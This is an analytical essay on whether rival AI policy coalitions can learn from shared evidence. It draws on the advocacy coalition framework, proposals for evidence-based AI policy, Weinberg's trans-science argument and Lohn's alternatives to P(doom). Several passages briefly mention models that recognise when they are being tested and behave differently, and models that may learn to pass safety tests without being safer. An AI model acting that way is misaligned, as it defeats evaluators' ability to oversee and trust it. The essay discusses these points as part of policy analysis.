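# Whether rival AI policy coalitions can share evidence about AI risk

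## What the advocacy coalition framework predicts about data and learning

The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of how public policy changes over a decade or more. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s, at first mostly from disputes over energy and the environment in the United States, to understand how technical information affects political fights. One of their hypotheses is that opponents learn more from each other when a problem has quantitative data and theory that they all accept.

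Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is an obvious place to test that hypothesis. People in the field disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they now have test scores, controlled trials, incident records and trend lines to argue over. If the hypothesis is right and these data are of the right kind, rival groups should come to agree on at least some of what divides them. Whether either condition holds is an open question, and examining it requires the framework's vocabulary.

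### Coalitions, beliefs and learning

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith study policy in units they call subsystems. A subsystem is the set of people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water policy in California. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible count researchers and specialist journalists among these people, along with legislators, officials, interest-group leaders and some judges.

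Nobody can follow hundreds of such actors one by one, so the framework groups them into advocacy coalitions, whose members share core beliefs about a policy problem and coordinate their action over years. People who think alike but never work together are not a coalition, and neither are people who cooperate only on a single bill. The coordination can be loose, and it is enough for allies to watch what each other do and respond with complementary moves. Most subsystems have between two and five coalitions.

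The framework sorts beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty, equality and the proper reach of government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and apply them to every subject. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy field and include how serious its main problem is, what causes it, whose welfare matters and how much markets should decide. Secondary beliefs are narrower and concern a particular cause, place, rule or budget. Around Lake Tahoe, for instance, participants held opposing policy core beliefs about whether to develop land or preserve it. Sabatier and Weible suggest that they might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

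The layers differ in how easily they change. People notice information that fits what they already believe and discount information that does not. They also remember defeats better than victories. Together these habits produce the "devil shift", Sabatier and colleagues' term for each side coming to see the other as more powerful and more wicked than it probably is. An actor under this pressure will give up a secondary belief long before admitting a weakness in the policy core. Changing a narrow belief also takes less evidence and requires fewer people to agree. For example, it is easier to change someone's mind about what causes air pollution in Los Angeles than about what causes it in the United States as a whole.

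In the advocacy coalition framework, policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in beliefs or intentions about policy aims or means that results from experience or information. It may take ten years or more, and it mainly affects secondary beliefs. It doesn't necessarily bring coalitions closer together, because a coalition also learns in this sense when it finds a better argument for what it already believed, which happens all the time. The learning that would matter for the AI dispute is rarer. It occurs when members of one coalition change a belief because of evidence that members of another also accept.

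### The hypothesis on accepted data and theory

The hypothesis is about this scarcer kind of learning, across belief systems. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expect more of it on problems "for which accepted quantitative data and theory exist" than on problems where data and theory are "generally qualitative, quite subjective, or altogether lacking". The hypothesis doesn't specify how much more learning to expect, and it doesn't predict agreement. It also has several requirements, and a body of evidence can meet some of them but not others.

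The advantage of "quantitative" evidence is that somebody else can recompute it. An opponent who distrusts a count can ask how it was made, which is a smaller dispute than one over whether a danger feels serious. Not every figure has this advantage. When an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at ten per cent, nobody else can rerun the procedure behind the number, so "quite subjective" describes it better than "quantitative" does. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) records this complaint among the objections that researchers on AI's present harms raise against those who worry about extinction, who they say attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence.

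The data must also be "accepted". The hypothesis doesn't specify who must accept them, but it concerns learning across belief systems, so people on both sides must. Even an excellent measurement fails this requirement if one coalition believes its opponents rigged it, while a rough one meets it if everybody relies on it. A fair test of the hypothesis needs a sign of acceptance that is separate from opponents changing their minds and comes before it, such as opponents citing the figure in their own arguments. If the change of mind is the only sign that they accept the figure, the hypothesis becomes true by definition.

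Coalitions need shared theory as well as shared data. Suppose two coalitions measure a lake's clarity by how far down a white disc stays visible, and agree that the distance has shrunk. This has no bearing on building permits until they also agree on how runoff from building sites clouds the lake. If one side blames runoff and the other blames a run of wet winters, they can accept every reading and still disagree about permits. More readings of the same kind will not help much.

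These requirements add up to what Jenkins-Smith, in *Democratic Politics and Policy Analysis* (1990), called the analytical tractability of a problem, meaning the degree to which data and theory that the disputing sides accept can answer it. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt expect little learning between coalitions on highly intractable issues, where there is great uncertainty and people disagree about the quality of the data or about which theories to use.

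In *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, Weible (2008) redefined tractability as a property of the experts studying a problem rather than of the problem itself. Weible renamed it "analytic compatibility", the extent to which the experts active in a subsystem share theories and methods, because how tractable a problem looks depends more on the state of existing theory and method than on the problem. Researchers can estimate compatibility from the disciplines in which the experts trained, although Weible warns against expecting too much of that measure. It avoids the trap described above because it is observable before anyone changes their mind.

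The two versions have different implications for AI. If tractability is a property of the problem, better instruments should increase it, but if it depends on the experts, better instruments may do little while those experts come from different schools, as they often do in AI. According to Bristow and colleagues, work on AI's present harms grew out of research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, while work on catastrophic risk has roots in control theory and in a community devoted to preventing human extinction. Many members of the two groups have never engaged with each other in depth. Weible would expect each coalition to listen to the experts whose approach supports what it already believes, and to use any remaining uncertainty against its rivals.

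Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expect learning to go best when there is enough conflict to hold people's attention but not so much that it hardens their positions. They expect it to work best in a forum where professional norms prevail and that is prestigious enough that experts from rival coalitions must attend.

### Natural systems, social systems and AI

In a companion hypothesis, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expect more learning across coalitions on problems that involve natural systems than on purely social or political ones, because many of the critical variables in natural systems "are not themselves active strategists" and because controlled experiments are more feasible. A firm may change its conduct when an inspector arrives, but a river does not change its flow when a regulator installs a gauge. Researchers also can't rerun an election with one law changed, but they can treat one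 pond and compare it with an untreated one.

AI does not fit neatly on either side of this line. It is easier to experiment on than most natural systems. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one sentence of its instructions and compare the results, whereas ecologists studying Lake Tahoe have no second copy of the lake to compare it with. Where outsiders have access to the same version of a model, people who distrust the first result can repeat the experiment. Few policy disputes offer better conditions than these for producing data that rival coalitions accept.

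AI meets the framework's conditions for learning less well than a river does, because some of what researchers study can act strategically. Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test has something like a strategy. The companies that build the models are strategists in the ordinary sense. They decide which tests to run, which results to publish and who gets access, and they know that regulators, customers and competitors will read what they publish. How much harm or good a model does also depends on how employers, criminals, hospitals and armies use it, and researchers mostly can't run controlled experiments on that.

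Much of the AI dispute also concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers cannot run experiments on them. Neither of the two reasons covers this limit.

So different questions about AI risk belong at different places on the scale. If Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith are right, coalitions should learn most easily about what an existing model does under stated conditions, and least easily about how institutions will respond to later models. This prediction rests on a hypothesis with thin support, since researchers have tested the natural-systems idea much less than the ideas about conflict and forums.

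### When only the brokers move

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith hypothesize that technical information can have important effects on policy, at least in the short run, by changing the views of policy brokers, even if it doesn't change the opposing coalition's views. A policy broker is an actor whose main concern is to limit conflict and find a workable settlement.

A broker is less committed than coalition members to either side's account of the problem, and so has less to lose by revising a view. Suppose a legislator wants a bill that both sides can accept, and test results persuade that legislator that one danger is real and another is exaggerated. The bill may change even though no lobbyist has changed their mind. Weible and Nohrstedt add that brokers may learn before the coalitions do and later help them learn from each other.

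Researchers have to identify brokers case by case, because a job title doesn't show who is one. Sabatier and Weible treat most administrative agencies as members of a coalition, though usually more moderate than their allies in interest groups. A government institute that tests AI models may therefore belong to a coalition rather than act as a broker. If one side comes to see the institute as belonging to the other, its test results become less useful for settling disputes. This hypothesis, too, is among those that researchers have tested least.

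In AI policy, a measurement that the fiercest opponents reject may still help produce a settlement if the people looking for one accept it.

### The four camps

Four broad outlooks on AI recur in the policy debate. The names given to them here are working labels.

The risk-focused camp worries most about catastrophe or loss of human control from advanced AI. Its members fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that the mistake might be irreversible. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces the camp to the online forum LessWrong and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre supported by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this network. In 2023 the camp's concerns gained support far beyond those circles, when the heads of leading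 AI companies and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Members disagree about a good deal, including Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety. Some regard it as the careful developer the world needs, and others as one more firm in a dangerous race.

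The normal-technology camp expects AI to spread gradually and stay controllable, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the view in an April 2025 essay. They think AI will transform a great deal, as electricity and the internet did, but they reject both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts.

The present-harms camp gives priority to harms that already exist, such as discrimination, surveillance and harm to workers. It formed in the mid-2010s around research on bias in software, including facial recognition and criminal sentencing tools. Its members tend to trace these problems to society and see AI as reflecting and worsening existing inequalities. They object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now.

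The pro-development camp sees slow or restricted AI development as the greater danger. Its members believe that each year of delay means deaths that better medicine would have prevented. They also suspect that safety rules will protect large incumbents from smaller rivals and give governments new means of control. The investor Marc Andreessen is a prominent voice in the camp. Writing around the end of 2025, Justen described its political wing as the strongest of the groups competing over AI in the Trump administration.

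Real people fit these descriptions imperfectly. Bristow and colleagues compared stereotypes of the risk-focused and present-harms camps and found that the two camps overlap, disagree internally and back many of the same policy proposals. They consider the most basic difference to be how likely each camp thinks it is that AI will become uncontrollable. The risk-focused camp thinks the probability is high enough to outweigh everything else, while the present-harms camp thinks it is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also report a difference in values, which no measurement will settle: the first camp wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the second wants to attend first to those who carry the heaviest burdens today.

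No study appears to have shown that the camps are advocacy coalitions in the framework's sense, and there are reasons to doubt it. The normal-technology camp has a shared outlook but lacks coordination, since according to Justen nobody lobbies or organises conferences on its behalf. Other people have coordinated without sharing an outlook, as in July 2025, when the populist strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren opposed the same attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would call such an alliance a coalition only if it lasted for years and rested on common policy core beliefs.

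Researchers who have applied the framework to AI found other groupings. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* (2025), a conference paper by Müller-Perron and a co-author, identifies two coalitions during the Biden administration, one for minimal regulation and one for stricter controls. This division cuts across the four camps, since people who fear extinction and people who fear biased software could both favour stricter controls. *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), which draws on news coverage from 2013 to 2023, traces a dominant coalition in China whose policy core beliefs moved from using AI to upgrade domestic industry towards using it to lead global AI governance in competition with the United States. The change was fast for policy core beliefs, which rarely change. It followed the entry of central and local government into the debate, and the paper does not attribute it to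 new data.

Part of the difficulty is that AI policy is young. Sabatier and Weible call a subsystem mature when its participants have specialised for an extended period and agencies, interest groups and research bodies have long had units devoted to the subject. They classed the water policy of one Californian creek as still in transition because its interest groups and researchers had been organised for only five to eight years, and much of AI policy is about that old. To show that the camps are coalitions, researchers would have to record participants' beliefs, ask them whom they coordinate with (as Weible did in a dispute over Californian marine reserves), and repeat this over time. Until then, any finding about whether "the camps" learned from a piece of evidence is about loose groups of people. Participants in a young field could also change their views more readily than the framework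 implies, if they have not yet settled into their positions.

### Three questions for each kind of evidence

Readers can use the hypothesis to examine any number cited in the AI dispute, whether it comes from a test, a trial, an incident database or a trend line.

A figure is accepted across coalitions when potential brokers and its producers' opponents use it. Agreement among the producers themselves counts for little. People may still accept that a figure is correct without thinking it important.

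*Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) uses AI regulation as an example of people interpreting shared evidence through different theories. Participants in the making of the European Union's AI Act had the same benchmarks, civil society reports and industry assessments, but their conclusions ranged from prohibition to voluntary governance. In the paper's deliberately simplified contrast, precautionary actors focus on the worst case and stress what cannot be reversed. Actors who want to promote AI emphasize benchmarks and economic statistics, reason from the most likely scenario and take lost opportunities into account.

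The effect of new data depends partly on which disputed belief it bears on. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an ensemble of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and evaluations. In most of the debates about AI risk, the speakers disagreed about forecasts and causal mechanisms. A podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but the sorting is useful because data that establishes a fact may not change the disputed forecast. The layer of belief also matters. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect good data to shift a secondary belief, such as whether a particular model can help with a particular task. They would expect data alone to change very few minds about a policy core belief, such as how serious a danger advanced AI poses.

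## The view that better measurement will narrow the dispute

Many AI policy researchers think the dispute persists largely because good evidence is scarce. Companies hold much of the relevant information, outsiders can check little of it, and people rely on intuition instead. On this view, governments could narrow the dispute by increasing the supply of evidence.

The view took shape during the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of large AI models to test them and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That month, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) noted that the debate had exposed disagreement about which risks deserve priority, when they will occur and who should deal with them. They placed themselves between people who want strong regulation against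 extreme risks and people who want none.

In July 2025 all seventeen of them, with three more scholars, published a fuller argument in *Science*. The group is mixed. It includes Arvind Narayanan, who helped name the normal-technology camp, and Dawn Song, who co-wrote a 2024 paper with Hinton and Bengio on managing extreme AI risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian sits on the board of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, and Alondra Nelson sits on its advisory board. Fei-Fei Li founded an AI company, and Sanjeev Arora worked part-time for Meta. Still, these are mostly academics who had already rejected both extremes, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the most committed opponents could agree.

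### What the *Science* paper proposes

Bommasani's group argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The second idea distinguishes the paper from a general appeal to science. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the purpose was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

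Policymakers first have to decide what counts as evidence, which varies by field. Health agencies rely on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also accept forecasts built on theory. For AI, the group recommends studying marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that a search engine would have found just as quickly, the marginal risk is close to zero.

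The group based its account of the current evidence on the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership. Scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and privacy violations already do harm. The evidence is only partial for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The group says experts make such different predictions about these risks because the evidence is partial, and the view that better measurement will narrow the dispute depends on that causal claim.

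Evidence about AI risk can improve quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence, a year after the first report found only partial evidence of AI-enabled hacking. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the 2026 report still had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Most of the group's proposals are ways to get information from companies. Developers would measure risks before releasing a model and would work with outside testers. Developers and testers would both publish the test conditions, including who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to report unfavourable results. These details matter because a reassuring result is weaker evidence if the testers had only two days and a restricted version of the model.

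Companies would also have to disclose their safety practices and evaluation results to the public as well as governments, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the ones who discover harms. Most of the 14 large developers in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored poorly on sharing how they reduce risk.

Outside researchers often have to get round a model's safeguards to find out how easily someone could misuse it, which breaks the developer's terms of service and exposes them to bans or lawsuits. The group wants legal protection for researchers who follow established rules and disclose flaws responsibly. Some 350 researchers and advocates had asked for this in an open letter in 2024, and American cybersecurity researchers already have similar protections.

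Researchers know least about what happens after release. The group recommends monitoring harms and offers the federal reporting scheme for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as one model. It points out that nobody has yet settled who must report an AI incident, what counts as one or whom to inform. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which several of the *Science* signatories helped write, applies the same approach to state policy.

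### From evidence to consensus

More data will not produce agreement if nobody is responsible for interpreting the data. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Many institutions produce evidence on AI and a few synthesise it, but Bommasani found none that forms consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this task.

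The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its authors reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and record dissent. Bommasani would begin with narrow technical questions, such as which tests measure what they are supposed to, or which models a rule should cover. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and researchers disagree about whether computing power is a reasonable proxy for risk.

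Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided for this by arguing that climate scientists were divided too, and that people with different priorities can still agree on how to measure things. But he concedes that the IPCC's search for consensus may lead it to play down extreme possibilities, because it is easier to agree on quantified expected outcomes. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process could reach agreement on many questions but leave out the ones that the risk-focused camp cares about most.

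Agreement on what to measure seems achievable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its priorities include harder tests of hacking ability, studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers, and evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. It argues that competitors can share much of this research with little disadvantage to themselves. However, people who contribute to a document on AI safety already think the subject deserves research, and agreeing on research priorities is easier than agreeing on the findings.

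### The strict version

Some people go further and conclude from the shortage of evidence that claims of AI catastrophe should carry little weight in policy until the evidence exists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most careful case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability of human extinction from AI.

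Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids, even though nobody has seen one strike, because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among forecasters with strong records on other subjects was 0.38 per cent.

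A good forecasting record does not help much either in judging estimates of very unlikely events, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly on those.

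If the second forecaster's floor is ε, the two forecasters' average scores differ by an amount of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of grading forecasts. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed to tell the two forecasters apart grows as 1/ε⁴. With a floor of 1 per cent, it is about a hundred million.

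The political conclusion also depends on the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, but they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

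Members of the pro-development camp make the argument more bluntly. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against SB 1047. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, and cites the academics in support. Their 2024 statement did ask for "a high evidentiary standard" before any "highly committal policy", but the *Science* paper doesn't repeat that demand. It warns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to delay regulation, and it cites *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which objects that high standards of proof favour inaction.

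Casado and Song appeared together at a conference in December 2024. Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on, and that Song criticised the rush of AI bills. They agreed that evidence was important. But Song's proposal included more transparency from developers and monitoring after release, while Casado asked governments in his essay to hold off on new kinds of regulation. People who support evidence-based policy can still disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is missing.

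### The milder version

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes catastrophic risk far more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Yet in *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) sympathises with their standard of evidence. Courts exclude rumours that might reasonably sway a private individual, and science is similarly strict. This strictness lets people who start from different assumptions agree on some facts. Cotra expects that relaxing the standard would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to well-designed AI regulation.

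Measurement can take decades to produce agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon emissions would warm the planet, 94 years before the first IPCC assessment. Cotra fears that such a delay could be fatal with AI, and thinks the evidence will almost certainly never be as strong as it is for climate change or tobacco. But Cotra thinks scientists might still reach a rougher consensus, strong enough to support serious technical standards, through shared experiments, argument and a record of whose predictions came true. Events have already settled some old disputes, such as whether developers would connect AI agents to the internet and let them run without a person supervising each step.

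Rapid progress may speed this up, since it gives researchers more to observe, but it also spoils experiments. When METR tried to follow up a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk doing their usual tasks without AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra still saw no settled method by September 2026 for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to pass the tests.

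### The steps of the argument

Taken together, these authors describe a sequence that would have to run as follows:

1. Researchers measure the capability or harm in dispute.
2. They publish the result and the conditions of the test.
3. Outsiders replicate it.
4. Rival camps accept it.
5. The camps revise the beliefs that divided them.

Bommasani's group argues in detail for publication and replication, which are the strongest parts of the case. It identifies specific obstacles, such as terms of service that deter outside testing, and proposes ways to remove them.

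The group also argues that researchers can measure what existing models do and what harm they cause, and it largely assumes that they can measure later dangers too. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers some support. It treats catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals nobody intended and causes a disaster, as a matter of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. It compares this to the uncertainty about the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is limited, however, because the astronomers knew which measurements they needed.

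Bommasani gives a partial argument that the findings would be accepted, expecting experts to accept them if the process is open to experts and free from outside pressure, and policymakers to follow. The 2026 International AI Safety Report offers some support for this, since Kapoor, Narayanan, Nelson and Hinton all contributed to it. But contributing to a report doesn't mean accepting its findings, and Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views.

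Proponents of this view mostly assume that better evidence will lead the camps to revise their beliefs. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's hypothesis would also have to predict that revision to support the view. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will happen. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call expert consensus on AI risk unlikely because the camps differ in worldview and in what they regard as good evidence. Narayanan signed the *Science* paper three months later. The two positions are compatible because better evidence can improve policy without bringing the camps together, but improving policy is a different reason for wanting better evidence than narrowing the dispute.

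The 2022 tournament partly supports their doubt. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. But the participants mostly exchanged arguments and had little new data, so the tournament did not test what better measurement would do.

Bommasani's group offers a way to make progress without this last step. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can agree in advance on what to do if a particular test or incident shows that it has. This doesn't require them to change their forecasts, but they do have to accept the same test.

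### What would count against it

If the camps disagree because evidence is scarce, they should disagree less about well-measured risks than about poorly measured ones, and they should converge as measurement improves. It would count against the view if outsiders replicated a measurement that bears directly on a disputed question, the opposing camps cited it in their own arguments, and their forecasts and demands were still as far apart several years later.

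AI-enabled hacking is a good candidate for such a test because the evidence has improved so fast. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. If the camps come to agree about how serious this danger is while remaining divided over loss of control, that would support the view. If they all accept the count but remain as divided about how serious the danger is, a lack of evidence probably did not cause their disagreement.

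Defenders of the view could always reply that the evidence was not yet good enough. To rule out this reply, each camp would have to write down beforehand which result would change its mind, and by how much.

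## The view that the decisive questions cannot yet be measured

For a camp to specify in advance which result would change its mind, someone must be able to obtain that result. Several writers who agree on little else doubt that anyone can. The camps disagree most about whether people will keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Nobody has built those systems, so on this view no amount of testing on existing ones will settle that question.

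### Questions beyond the reach of experiment

The argument is older than the AI dispute. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory in Tennessee, was concerned about what scientists should tell a public that wanted firm answers about radiation and reactors. In *Science and Trans-Science*, he coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer.

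One of his examples is the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the rate by half a per cent. Regulators cared about that dose because it was close to the yearly limit they had accepted for the public. But researchers would need about 8 billion mice to check the half per cent directly at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million at 60 per cent confidence.

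They could extrapolate from high doses, but the answer depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the effect grows with the square of the dose. If so, and if 30 roentgens still double the mutation rate, 150 millirems would raise it by only 0.0025 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if the effect is linear. Two scientists could therefore accept every high-dose measurement and still disagree by a factor of 200 about the effect of the low dose.

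Weinberg's engineering examples are closer to AI. To estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, engineers trace how component failures could combine and use the known failure rate of each part. Weinberg distrusted the results, which were around one in ten million per reactor per year, because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Checking the estimate directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Engineers can build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine and test it until it breaks, but they don't build one for a project like the Aswan Dam.

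The prototype problem is worse for AI, because a full-scale trial of a system that might escape human control would expose people to the danger in dispute. Researchers can test weaker systems, but tests of a model that cannot overpower its overseers give only indirect evidence about one that might. The outcome also depends on how particular governments, companies and criminals would behave, and Weinberg thought science would probably never be able to predict well how individuals behave.

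This is a strong case, but it does not show that the questions are permanently unanswerable. A letter to the journal *Minerva* replying to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, distinguishes questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. Weinberg's examples include both. Many questions about future AI seem to be of the second kind, since researchers will be able to examine the systems once somebody builds them, though the risk-focused camp worries that this may be too late.

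Weinberg still thought experts should contribute to debates on such questions. In the argument over supersonic airliners, he considered the link between sunlight and skin cancer a scientific matter, the decision to build the aircraft a political one, and the effect of exhaust gases on the ozone layer partly trans-scientific. For questions like the last, he favoured formal hearings with cross-examination, like those American licensing boards held for reactors. Such hearings can force each side to state its assumptions, although they can't supply the missing experimental evidence.

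### Separating chance from ignorance

In practice, people who cannot measure the risk of an AI catastrophe often state a probability instead. The probabilities are far apart. In one forecasting study, a "concerned" group put the risk at 25 per cent and a sceptical group at 0.1 per cent. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability is the wrong tool here, because it mixes up chance and ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

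Uncertainty about a die roll can come from chance, when we don't know which side will come up, or from ignorance, when we don't know what is on the sides. Probability handles chance well, so it suits ordinary cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes far more from ignorance than from chance. One study found that AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This measurement is useful, but it doesn't show how real crises will develop or how far leaders will defer to a machine's advice.

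Lohn's main illustration is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? There are three reasonable answers:

- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so your best estimate of the probability is 1/3.
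- Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

In this technical sense, belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If you turned the die over and saw the other three sides, all three answers would become the same number.

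The terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics in which, unlike in ordinary probability, Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 1. Suppose a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but not a Belief of 0.2 in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from the testimony and Mustard may still be guilty.

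Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk give three numbers instead of one: their certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), their certainty that there will not (N), and their ignorance (I), which together add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), leaving ignorance out. The table applies these measures to the die and to two experts who both say "25 per cent".

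| Case | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with great ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Both experts put the chance of disaster at one in four, so a newspaper would report them as saying the same thing. The first expert claims to understand the situation completely, so that only chance remains. A policymaker who trusts this expert can weigh the cost of prevention against the risk, as an insurer would, and has no reason to wait for more research. The second expert has almost no evidence in either direction and can rule out almost nothing. This expert's estimate tells the policymaker very little about how likely a catastrophe is, and research could change it completely.

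In a third possibility, [0.25, 0, 0.75], people say "probability" but mean Belief. They have substantial evidence for catastrophe and none against it, but there is a great deal they don't know.

Lohn uses the same arithmetic to show that the two groups in the forecasting study could have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe, despite their hugely different probabilities. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the sceptics' probability would be 0.1 per cent and the concerned group's 25 per cent. The groups would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they knew. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and the reasons the two groups gave suggest that their Beliefs also differed.

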